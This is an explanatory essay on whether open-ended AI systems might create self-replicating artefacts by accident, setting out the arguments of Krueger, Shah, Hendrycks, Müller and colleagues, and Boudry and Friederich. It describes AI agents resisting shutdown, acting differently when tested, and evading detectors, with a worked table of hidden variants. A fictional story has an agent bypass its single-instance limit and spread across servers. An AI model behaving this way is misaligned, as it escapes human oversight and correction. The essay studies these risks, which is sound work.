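# How open-ended AI systems might create self-replicating processes by accident, and why nobody might notice

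## What replicators and open-ended AI systems are

An accidental replicator is something that multiplies by copying, even though making a replicator was not a goal of the AI system that produced it or of the people who run that system. It could be a passage of text, a computer program or, in principle, a physical object. In a 2019 online discussion, the AI researcher David Krueger raised the possibility that open-ended AI systems, which keep producing new things with no fixed end point, might create such replicators. The concepts of replicators and open-endedness are both older. Biologists and philosophers worked out what a replicator is while arguing about genes. The study of open-endedness began in artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce in software the endless novelty of biological evolution.

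### Being copied, copying oneself and evolving

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wanted a word more general than "gene", and in 1982 he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The definition doesn't specify who or what does the copying, so a page on a photocopier qualifies. Genes qualify too, but they need a great deal of molecular machinery around them, so they are less self-sufficient than the phrase "self-replicating molecules" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out that no biologist has ever thought a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start replicating on its own.

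Replicators therefore differ in how much of their own copying they do. A bacterium carries most of the machinery it needs and requires little besides nutrients. A biological virus carries instructions but uses a cell's machinery. A photocopied page supplies only its text. If a replicator cannot copy itself, whatever copies it is its host, which can be a cell, a person or a program.

Dawkins's definition is wide enough to include a holiday photograph that backup software copies every night with the rest of the disk. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) summarises his distinction between active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, and passive ones, which don't. Its example of a passive replicator is a section of DNA that the cell never transcribes. The photograph is also passive, since the software would copy any other file just as often.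 The active sense is the useful one for by-products of AI, so "replicator" here means anything that gets copied and whose own features affect how often it is copied.

Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, which could have an indefinitely long line of descendants, from dead-end ones, which could not. Most genes in a human body are dead ends, because the cells that hold them can divide only a limited number of times. The same distinction applies to messages. If a server sends a notice to fifty employees, the fifty copies are dead ends if the employees cannot forward them, but if they can, each copy could have descendants of its own.

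Evolution requires more than copying. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. In a 1985 version, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he called these principles both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Applied to copies, these Darwinian conditions are that copies vary, that later copies inherit the variations, and that the variations affect how much each is copied. Lewontin stressed that inheritance may run through genes or culture, and that individuals need not compete for anything scarce.

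The copying does not have to be exact, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that selection can work wherever offspring resemble their parents to some positive degree, with faithful replication as a special case. Perfect copying produces no new variants for selection to act on, so something that copies itself perfectly can spread without evolving.

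Chain letters plausibly meet all three conditions, even though a letter cannot copy itself. *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) examines letters that circulated mainly by photocopier between 1980 and 1995. They averaged about 2,000 characters, roughly the length of a gene, and changed as they passed from person to person. Variation and inheritance clearly hold, because the texts differ and enough of each letter survives in its copies for the researchers to work out a family tree. It is harder to tell from a family tree whether wording affects the rate of copying. Still, the letters combined a death threat with a request to pass them on, and it is difficult to explain their circulation without that text.

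A computer virus comes closer to copying itself, because its code includes the instructions for putting that code onto other machines, which supply the hardware and software needed for copying. But a simple virus makes exact copies, so inheritance is complete and there are no variants that could copy at different rates. If programmers release altered versions, the whole collection of versions can meet the conditions, with people supplying the variation.

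Bacteria meet the three conditions on their own. Errors in copying DNA produce variants, daughter cells inherit them, and some variants divide sooner than others. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains in more nutrient broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the total, even though neither takes food from the other.

### How fast copies multiply

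Whether a replicator spreads depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new copies each copy produces. Suppose a chain letter asks each reader to send twenty copies, and one reader in ten complies. Then R is 20 × 0.1 = 2, and each round of letters is twice as large as the last. If only one reader in twenty complies, R is 1 and the number of letters in circulation holds steady. At one in twenty-five, R is 0.8 and the letter dies out.

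R by itself gives no speed, because a round of copying may take a second or a month. The doubling time, d, is the time in which the number of copies doubles. If it stays constant, the number of copies at time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number at the start. If a round of the imaginary letter takes a week and R is 2, then d is one week, and ten letters become 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 letters in circulation after ten weeks. At an R of 0.8 the same ten letters dwindle to about one. For any R above 1, and rounds of length g, the doubling time is g × ln 2 / ln R. An R of 1.5 with three-day rounds therefore gives a doubling time of just over five days. (This treats each letter as out of circulation once its reader has answered it or thrown it away.) The formula describes growth while hosts and materials are plentiful, and it fails once they run short.

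Small differences in d matter because d is in the exponent. Lewontin reports experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA, a molecule related to DNA. They mixed RNA's chemical building blocks with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and under suitable conditions some of these copied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One mutant was resistant to a substance that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the inhibitor present, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. If equal numbers of the two grow freely with the inhibitor for 41 minutes, the original multiplies by 2^10, about a thousand, and the mutant by 2^20.5, about 1.5 million, so the mutant ends up outnumbering the original by more than 1,400 to one. Nothing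 in the tube has a goal, and the mutant's advantage depends on what else is in the mixture.

### Open-ended AI systems

People have used "open-ended" loosely for any process that keeps producing interesting things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more strictly: a system is open-ended, from an observer's perspective, if and only if the sequence of artefacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artefact can be anything the system produces, such as a program, a research paper or a game strategy.

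The observer has a model that predicts future artefacts from those already seen, and a loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. Write ℓ(t, T) for the loss on artefact T when the observer has seen everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E stands for the average over chance. An observer who stopped learning at time t would always have a worse surprise ahead. The system is learnable if, for any t < t′ < T,

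E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that having seen more of the past makes any given future artefact easier to predict.

Each requirement rules out cases that the other would allow. Random noise on a television is learnable, since an observer can work out its statistics, but after that the noise offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, there is always novelty, but the observer learns nothing useful because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

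Because both requirements depend on an observer's model and loss, a system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs new but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them new and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace engineering understands every design and finds none new. The choice of loss also matters because it determines which features the observer tries to predict. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers attends to the methods and ignores the font. The features an observer tracks may or may not include a tendency to get copied.

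The definition also covers systems that eventually stop producing novelty. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. They count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended for human players, who found its successive strategies surprising and could learn from them. Their other example is POET, which breeds simulated obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them. It must stop producing surprises once the agents can solve every terrain its format allows. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, were not open-ended, because an observer who had modelled a fixed training set would eventually stop being surprised.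 But they thought it possible to build open-ended systems around such models, for instance by having a model recombine ideas while an external check picks out the valid results.

AlphaGo, AdA and POET all worked inside games or simulations. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition and discusses work whose products can more easily reach the world outside the computer. In one 2024 project, language models carry out a whole research cycle, from hypothesis to finished paper. Another project, REAL-X, is an architecture that lets robots teach themselves to interact with their surroundings and apply what they have learned to new tasks. Both come close to meeting the definition, but as with AdA, there is a question of when the novelty levels off. Sheth and colleagues class AI agents that work autonomously or keep adapting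 as "traditional" unless their output also stays novel and learnable. For example, an agent that spends a year clearing a company's support tickets in much the same way as in its first week is not open-ended.

The definition of open-endedness does not require copying. An open-ended system might make each artefact only once, and a machine can make copies without being open-ended, as a photocopier does. Open-endedness becomes relevant to replication when a system puts many different artefacts into surroundings that contain hosts. Strictly, a system stops being open-ended for human observers once they can no longer learn from what it makes, but it keeps making artefacts after that point, and hosts may go on copying them.

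### Three ways an AI system can give rise to a replicator

An AI agent may have copying as its goal, because someone built it to spread a program to as many machines as possible or because training left it with that aim. The program then spreads because the agent is trying to spread it.

Copying may instead serve some other goal of the system. An agent whose task is to keep a website online might install spare copies of itself on other servers, and those copies might do the same. Another example is a system that writes posts and is rewarded for how often people share them, because copying the posts is a means of getting attention.

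The system may also be indifferent to whether it produces a replicator. Suppose an AI agent writes a short file of working notes to help it finish a programming job. Other agents and a few programmers find the file useful and paste it into their own projects, adding or cutting lines as they go. One version happens to include the instruction "keep this file in every new project", and projects that inherit this version pass it on more often than the others do. This is indifferent production, because the agent that wrote the first file had no preference for or against any of it. The replicator is accidental as long as the people running the agent did not want one either. If a marketing firm had set the same agent to writing slogans in the hope that some would catch on, the agent might be just as indifferent, but a slogan that spread would not be an accidental replicator because the firm wanted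 it to spread.

Nothing in the example needs to have the goal of being copied. The blogger bturtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, applies the point to language models themselves: "'Want' has nothing to do with it", since traits that cause more copies become more common whether or not anything aims to produce those copies. The example doesn't require high intelligence either. The agent only has to write notes that others find useful, and the notes, like the photocopied letters, have no intelligence at all. Whether they spread depends on their content and on the habits of the people or AI systems that come across them.

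## The case that accidental replicators are an overlooked danger

Most arguments that AI could threaten humanity depend on intelligence. They describe a system that has a goal in conflict with people's goals and prevails because it plans better than they do. Krueger's 2019 remarks about replicators came from a discussion of one version of this argument, the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable. He was unsure whether this idea is true, but he denied that the danger depends on it. He wrote that a system need not be very rational to endanger human survival, because it could "just be a very powerful replicator/optimizer".

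Other researchers have a similar worry, based on evolutionary biology. They expect natural selection to favour the AI systems that spread best, whatever their makers intended. Both groups conclude, from different premises, that something can be dangerous without being cleverer than people.

### Krueger's argument

Krueger thought that intelligence is one of the features that let one form of life out-compete another, but that fitness depends on others too. In biology, fitness is roughly success at leaving descendants, which an organism can achieve by breeding fast, tolerating bad conditions or living off other organisms. Krueger thought that AI systems with many different profiles of cognitive and physical abilities could be dangerous, including a system with serious flaws that is very good at a few strategically important skills and thinks much faster than people. But he was also "somewhat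 concerned about replicators in practice", because open-ended AI systems acting in the real world might create them accidentally or indifferently, and people might not notice soon enough.

He made these points across several short replies and never set them out in order. As a chain of premises, they come to something like this:

1. Fitness has many components, and intelligence is only one of them.
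2. Something with little or no intelligence could therefore do people great harm if it multiplied well enough.
3. Open-ended AI systems will put many new things into the real world, with no preference about whether anyone or anything copies them.
4. Some of those things will be replicators with an R above 1 in the surroundings where they land.
5. At least one of these could do serious harm before people recognise it and act.
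6. People should therefore be more cautious about open-ended systems, above all about systems they think benign.

The first premise is partly a matter of definition. The second is a claim about what is possible, and infectious disease shows that it is true of living things. Premises 3 to 5 are empirical predictions, and Krueger claimed only that they "might" be true. The last step is a practical judgement that depends on how likely premises 3 to 5 are and on the downsides of the extra caution.

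Open-endedness matters most to premise 4. Suppose that one artefact in a million would spread if it reached the right hosts. If a system makes a million different artefacts, and the odds for each are independent, the probability that at least one is a replicator is about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e). With ten million, it is almost certain. Making the same harmless artefact a million times does not raise the probability. Nobody knows the true rate, and for some kinds of artefact it may be zero, in which case making more of them would never produce a replicator.

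Krueger singled out "benign" systems because people tend to judge a system by its aims and abilities. The agent in the earlier example, whose working notes spread from project to project, would pass that check because it had a harmless task and did it well. To find the problem, an inspector would have had to look at what happened to the notes afterwards, and nobody has much reason to follow the by-products of a system that works.

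To show that intelligence can be beside the point, Krueger used an extreme case: grey goo, a hypothetical mass of tiny machines that turn any matter they touch into more of themselves. He supposed that the goo could duplicate itself once a minute, and wrote that any appreciable quantity would almost certainly consume the Earth in less than a day. Starting from 1 kg, the number of doublings n needed to reach the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10^24 kg satisfies

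2^n = 6 × 10^24, so n = log2(6 × 10^24) ≈ 82

which at one doubling a minute takes an hour and 22 minutes. The starting quantity hardly matters. A speck weighing a trillionth of a gram would need only about fifty minutes more. The doubling time matters in full proportion: at one doubling a day the process takes 82 days, and at one a month nearly seven years. Most of the change also comes at the very end. After an hour, with 22 minutes to go, the goo would amount to about a five-millionth of the Earth.

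Krueger added a large caveat about transport and how the goo is distributed at the start. If the goo starts in one place, the copies in the middle soon run out of material to consume, and only those at the edge can keep multiplying. If the edge advances at a steady speed, the volume behind it grows with the cube of time, which is far slower than repeated doubling. To reach the opposite side of the planet in 82 minutes, the edge would have to cover 20,000 km of surface at about 4 km per second, or about twelve times the speed of sound. At walking pace, it would take more than five months.

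The calculation doesn't include intelligence, so the example supports premise 2, but it doesn't support premises 3 to 5. It assumes the goo has energy and usable material everywhere, and it doesn't show that such a thing could exist or that an AI system could make one. Krueger himself stressed the word "hypothetical". Rohin Shah, who was arguing the other side, thought the general worry wasn't specific enough to act on.

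### Why makers might neither foresee nor recognise one

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that the people who build an open-ended system mostly don't choose what it makes, which would support Premises 3 and 4. In ordinary machine learning, a developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, so the reward closely matches the goal. In an open-ended search, the developer rewards something indirect, such as novelty or survival, hoping the search will produce useful things. The developer sets the incentives and the surroundings, much as a regulator does for an economy or a designer does for a large online game.

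Biological evolution shows how far products can stray from incentives. Its only incentive is to survive and reproduce, yet it produced intelligent people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues also point to interventions in living ecosystems. People released cane toads in Australia to deal with another problem, but the toads failed to solve it and did great ecological damage. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". These examples support a slightly different point from Krueger's, because everyone already knew that toads and bees replicate. People misjudged how a known replicator would behave in new surroundings, and the behaviour of an artefact that nobody has thought of as a replicator is presumably even harder to predict.

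Some of the evidence points the other way. Foxes evolved through an open-ended process, yet breeders tamed them in only thirty generations, so the products of such a process can respond well to later shaping. Ecoffet and colleagues say it remains unclear whether anyone can reconcile creativity with control. One of their open problems is how to search for good designs without ever trying out a catastrophic one. This is especially hard with replicators, because the obvious way to find out whether hosts will copy something is to give it to them.

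They also conceded in 2020 that open-ended search was too expensive to run in the real world, so its products would develop in simulation and reach the world only when someone moved them there. This weakened the worry at the time, but the barrier is now lower for digital work. The paper-writing language models that Sheth and colleagues discuss produce their artefacts in the same form that people and programs use.

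A developer may see everything a system makes and still not see how powerful it is. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give this failure its own category. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. They list high replication speed among the abilities that could make a system prepotent. They compare this to a virus that kills a large organism as a side effect of taking cells apart to copy itself. The virus has to get past the immune system, but that is a narrow problem that doesn't require general intelligence. Critch and Krueger therefore treat abilities of this kind as "minimum viable existential risks", meaning that a system might threaten human survival with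 one of them and little else.

Critch and Krueger sort the ways a prepotent technology could reach the world by asking questions about its developers. If a single team was mainly responsible and failed to recognise that the technology was or would become prepotent, they classify the event as "unrecognized prepotence". The category includes technology that becomes prepotent only after its release, which matters for replicators because a file or program may have no unusual power until it reaches hosts.

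Accidental replicators fit this heading imperfectly. ARCHES discusses AI systems that replicate, whereas an accidental replicator may be something an AI system made, with no more intelligence than a photocopied letter. And if several systems and their users each contributed part of the replicator, no single team would be responsible, and the event would fall under "uncoordinated" development instead. In Critch and Krueger's example of that heading, one group's deployed system learns of an algorithm that another group published openly and gains the ability it lacked, so neither group built the dangerous combination.

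ARCHES uses what it calls the human fragility argument to explain how a replicator could kill people without being hostile to them. People need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, along with oxygen, liquid water and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore be fatal to people, even if they were only side effects. The argument applies to something that can already change the whole planet, and Critch and Krueger state that they are not trying to show that any such catastrophe is likely.

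### Selection among AI systems

The evolutionary argument begins with AI systems that people make and copy on purpose. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims hold, the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

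His first claim relies on the conditions Lewontin set out. Agents will vary, because armies and companies want different agents for different jobs. New agents will resemble older ones, because developers reuse data, designs and training environments, and agents may imitate each other. Some agents will spread more than others, because users prefer some products and competitors imitate the ones that sell.

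"Selfish" is used here as a technical term for behaviour that tends to spread an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, does this without planning to. It makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. A system could therefore be selfish in this sense while doing exactly what its owner asked.

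Hendrycks expects several undesirable traits to help agents spread. An agent that only seems useful may win as many users as one that is useful. An agent that a company has built into its daily operations is hard to switch off, so it lasts. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, and a company under pressure may find that the first gets better results.

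To show that none of this depends on biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes in a population. In its usual form it reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where z is the value of the trait in each agent, w is the number of successors the agent has, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of the trait from one round to the next. The covariance term measures selection: it is positive if agents with more of the trait have more successors. The last term averages the changes that happen between an agent and its successors.

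Suppose half of all agents are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0), and that in each round the hard ones have 1.2 successors on average and the easy ones 1.0. Then the mean number of successors, w̄, is 1.1, the covariance between z and the number of successors is 0.05, and the share of agents that are hard to switch off rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50 to about 54.5 per cent. After twelve rounds it is about 90 per cent. This can happen even if nobody prefers agents that are hard to switch off, as long as the easy ones get switched off a little more often.

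Human correction enters through the last term. If developers restored a working off switch in one out of every twelve successors of the hard agents, the term would be −0.05 in the first round and would exactly cancel the selection. So although AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions quite easily, whether selection prevails over correction depends on how strong it is compared with the changes people make on purpose, and on how often each happens. Hendrycks thinks selection will prevail because competition discourages companies from spending effort on correction, and because the rounds may become very short once AI systems develop other AI systems. If agents revised one another every hour and people reviewed them once a month, about 700 rounds would pass between reviews.

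The evidence for these reasons is mixed. Hendrycks traces a history from Deep Blue, the chess program whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks whose abilities surprise even their developers. This history suggests that developers have given up transparency for better performance. But people chose to do this while they fully controlled which systems to build and copy, so the history is stronger evidence that people will willingly give up control than that they will lose it through evolution.

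### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published a paper in PNAS on evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios by whether people still do the selecting. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria of selection, well or badly, and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that no one directs, and human control erodes. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Ecoffet and colleagues describe one such system, Tierra, a population of self-copying programs in a shared computer memory, where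 parasites evolved and then parasites of the parasites.

According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues accept that AI under breeder-like control is less likely to cause a catastrophe. They still don't think the breeder scenario is safe, partly because of what AI developers select for. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, so farmers could do it for thousands of years without losing control of their herds. AI developers, however, select for high scores on tests of cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says this kind of selection will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape control.

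Another reason is that breeders judge systems by their results. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that tests of complex evolvable systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will look at how a system behaves, which limits their chances of catching rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 runs would miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time, and a million uses after release would then cause ten disasters on average. The chance of catching the failure is even lower if the system can tell that it is being tested, since it may behave differently in use.

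The breeder scenario could then turn into the ecosystem scenario without anyone deciding it should. Müller and colleagues think a system that can deceive people can use the leverage this gives it over them to extend its abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between the scenarios useful but note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that no measurable threshold separates them.

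Once something is replicating, attempts to suppress it can make it harder to suppress. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control on AI reproduction to have the same effect. In an imaginary population of a million copies of a program, ten have a variation that hides them from a detector. Each round, the detector deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply tenfold.

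| After round | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |

The total falls by nearly 99 per cent over the first two rounds, so the campaign looks like a success. By the fourth round, the population is growing tenfold and the detector misses almost all of it. This result depends on the ten hidden copies at the start, or on new variants that are just as hard to detect. If the program copied itself exactly and had no hidden variants, the detector would delete copies faster than the survivors could replace them, and the population would die out.

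Müller and colleagues think these risks could arise before AI reaches human level. Biology suggests, they write, that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point" (quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). Their example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects. They also argue that AI and people draw on common resources, so a system that replicates efficiently will eventually divert some that people need to survive. This second argument doesn't depend on manipulation or even evolution, only on growth that continues for long enough.

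The rabies virus is good evidence that manipulation requires no intelligence, but weaker evidence that manipulation could appear soon, because the virus evolved in animal hosts over a very long time. Müller and colleagues answer that AI could evolve far faster than organisms do. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, which a virus can't, and it can improve by design rather than through chance mutations. It might also borrow functions from elsewhere, as bacteria do when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might work out which function it needs in order to replicate, then find the code and add it.

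These points are in some tension, because fast evolution by design requires a capable designer, while the rabies example was meant to show that a replicator doesn't need to be capable. Both can be true if the host supplies the intelligence. A simple text or program could spread through capable AI agents that rewrite and improve it for their own reasons.

Müller and colleagues admit that opinions differ widely on how serious the threat is. They rely on the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Krueger's plea for caution has much the same logic and the same weakness. Precaution can't justify a particular measure until someone says what it costs and how much it would help.

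### A fictional outbreak

*Agentic Mess*, a 2023 short story developed at an AI Safety Camp, follows one outbreak from beginning to end. It is meant as an example, not a prediction. In the story, a small group of open-source developers builds an agent that rewrites its own scripts to raise its average score on a set of tests. They think self-replication is unlikely, but they add a routine that stops the agent from running more than one instance of itself.

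At first the routine works, and each attempt to start a second instance produces an error. The agent treats the error as a bug that makes it unstable and, with help from an outside language model, works around it. Its copies make further copies until the server is full. The next day a developer notices far more scores than she expected, though they have risen only slightly. She saves the code and switches off the server, but new results keep arriving because some copies are already running elsewhere.

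Nobody has been harmed yet, and the agent has no plan beyond its test scores. The first harm comes from the number of copies, which clog servers and overload other services with requests. The developers publish fragments of the code so that others can find and delete the copies, and this works for a while. But the copies differ slightly, and those that the detectors miss survive. Later versions break into servers and compete for computing power. Online services fail, then supply chains, and many cities have blackouts and empty supermarkets.

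Up to this point the damage comes from replication and competition, without any plan to harm humanity. Then one agent restores order, wins public support and ends up controlling most technical infrastructure, which is closer to the familiar plot about an AI that seizes power. The copying is also not strictly accidental. The agent starts running copies because they help it share out tasks and try several strategies at once, so replication serves another goal of the system, even though its makers tried to prevent copying.

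The developer in the story notices the copies within a day, but by then it is too late. That part of the plot requires very little evolution or intelligence. The rest requires more, and the writers acknowledge that they speculated about how far an agent built on language models could improve itself, and that the approach might fail in reality.

### Replication without evolution, evolution without accident

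Krueger's argument depends on open-ended systems accidentally producing replicators that don't die out. If that never happens, the argument fails, however strong natural selection may be among AI systems. The argument doesn't depend on evolution, because his grey goo would be just as destructive if every copy were perfect.

Hendrycks's argument and that of Müller and colleagues don't depend on replicators arising by accident. In both arguments, the replicators can be commercial products that companies openly copy to meet demand, but the copies change in a direction people don't want. These arguments fail if AI systems don't vary in heritable ways that affect how much they spread, or if people keep enough control over which versions get copied.

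Hendrycks, like Müller and colleagues, focuses on successful systems, which many people use and many developers imitate. But Krueger's accidental replicator could come from an obscure system that nobody thinks worth watching. If it copied itself exactly, deleting copies would not select for resistant ones, and a single good detector might be enough to get rid of it. If its hosts altered it as they passed it on, it would start to evolve as well, and the versions the detector missed would survive and spread.

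## The case that the worry is misplaced

Sceptics doubt that AI development is likely to produce a replicator by accident, or that the possibility should change what anyone does, though few deny that a replicator could be dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised both doubts with Krueger in 2019. Two philosophers later drew on evolutionary biology to make a fuller case against the claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish.

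### Shah's objections

Shah argued that intelligence is the main thing to worry about. Developers work hard to make AI systems more intelligent, which could plausibly let those systems out-compete people, but they are not trying to make systems that replicate as fast as possible.

Good replicators rarely come about by luck, which strengthens the case against worrying about accidental ones. A bacterium copies itself well because selection has favoured its better-copying ancestors for billions of years. The fast-copying RNA mutants in Spiegelman's test tubes needed an enzyme that already copied RNA. If nobody has optimised an artefact for spreading, its R (the average number of new copies each copy produces) will usually be well below 1. By contrast, developers make each generation of models more intelligent, so a dangerous level of intelligence doesn't require a coincidence.

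Krueger gave several answers, some better than others. He wrote that intelligence has many facets, and that an AI far better than people at a small fraction of them could still outmanoeuvre humanity. That may be true, but it still involves outwitting people, so it doesn't rebut Shah's point. He also wrote that society is trying to make systems as competitive as possible at narrow, profitable tasks. Some of those tasks do reward spreading, as in viral advertising, but in that case the advertiser wants the replicator, so it isn't accidental.

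His remark about accidents answers the objection. We can use developers' aims to predict what they will make on purpose, but they are much less useful for predicting by-products. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics breed resistant bacteria without meaning to. Shah's argument still holds as an estimate of probability: an outcome that nobody wants is less likely than one that companies spend billions on. How much less likely depends on how many artefacts AI systems release and what share of them would spread, and nobody has measured that share. The lack of optimisation also protects people only at the start, because once something with heritable variation has an R above 1, selection can improve its copying without a developer's help.

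Shah's other objection was practical. He wrote that plenty of things could out-compete people, but that this wouldn't change what he did unless someone named a specific thing that will plausibly exist. He compared the worry to the more absurd claim that aliens may have buried a weapon under the Earth's surface that will explode tomorrow. Nobody can rule out such a weapon, but there is no reason to act on the possibility.

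Krueger answered that recognising extra risk factors that are hard to anticipate, and perhaps hard to detect, should make people more pessimistic, or even paranoid, especially about "benign" systems. This doesn't fully answer Shah, because Krueger didn't say what a more paranoid developer would do differently.

The alien comparison also has a weakness. Nobody knows of any process that buries alien weapons, but people have seen copying take off in chain letters, programs and molecules, so they know roughly what to look for. Health authorities investigate clusters of unexplained pneumonia before anyone has identified the germ, and developers could likewise look for unexplained copying without having a specific replicator in mind. Whether the search would be worth the effort depends on how likely the accident is, so the practical objection rests largely on Shah's argument about what developers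 optimise.

### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions but think this implies little. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they apply to both a wolf pack and a kennel of spaniels. In the wild, selfish behaviour usually helps an animal reproduce. In a kennel, breeders tend not to breed dogs that attack people, so meekness spreads. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions, which kennels also meet, but then predicts the traits that blind selection produces in the wild.

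They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" to describe the difference. Evolving populations differ in how faithfully their members are copied, how much a small change alters fitness, and whether traits pass only from parents to offspring or also between unrelated individuals. In the purest Darwinian cases, small undirected variations pass down separate lines of descent. AI development is far from that because engineers partly foresee what a change will do, companies borrow freely from each other, and a new system may be very different from the last one. Above all, intelligent agents do the selecting, which matters even if the variation is random.

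Boudry and Friederich therefore use control of reproduction as the test. If people decide which animals breed, the animals are domesticated, and if the animals regain that control, they have gone feral. House cats are a borderline case, since most of them choose their own mates. AI so far counts as domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made altered copies of itself. This doesn't make AI safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as some people breed dogs to fight, but these would still be traits that somebody wanted.

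Hendrycks expects competition to override what breeders want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite economic and national competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished failures. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at the airline Pan Am, and the costly legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes it harder to list the ways it can fail, and that its inner workings are more opaque. Accidental replicators also differ from air crashes in that customers can't punish a company for a by-product nobody has noticed.

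Biologists also dispute the common assumption that domestic species are the ones under human control. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that these species emerged from a wider range of interactions, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. If control was often missing, the history of farm animals is a weaker precedent for keeping AI under control, though Boudry and Friederich could give up the word "domesticated" and still claim that control matters.

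The argument's larger limitation as an answer to Krueger's worry is that it covers AI systems but not the things they make. In the earlier example of working notes that spread from project to project, the model that wrote the notes could be fully domesticated while nobody controlled the copying of the file. Boudry and Friederich think that when people copy songs, rituals or beliefs without much reflection, the process is relatively blind, and what spreads can work against people's interests, as superstitions and addictions do. Their account would class the spread of such a file as blind too. Their case against Hendrycks is strong, but it hardly applies to by-products. They also admit that AI systems might go feral through human error, "or perhaps via some hitherto not contemplated route".

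### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides disagree about how to classify one particular system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that breeds coding agents. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. Each agent consists of ordinary code, such as instructions and tools, wrapped around a language model that never changes. The program starts with one agent in an archive and repeats five steps:

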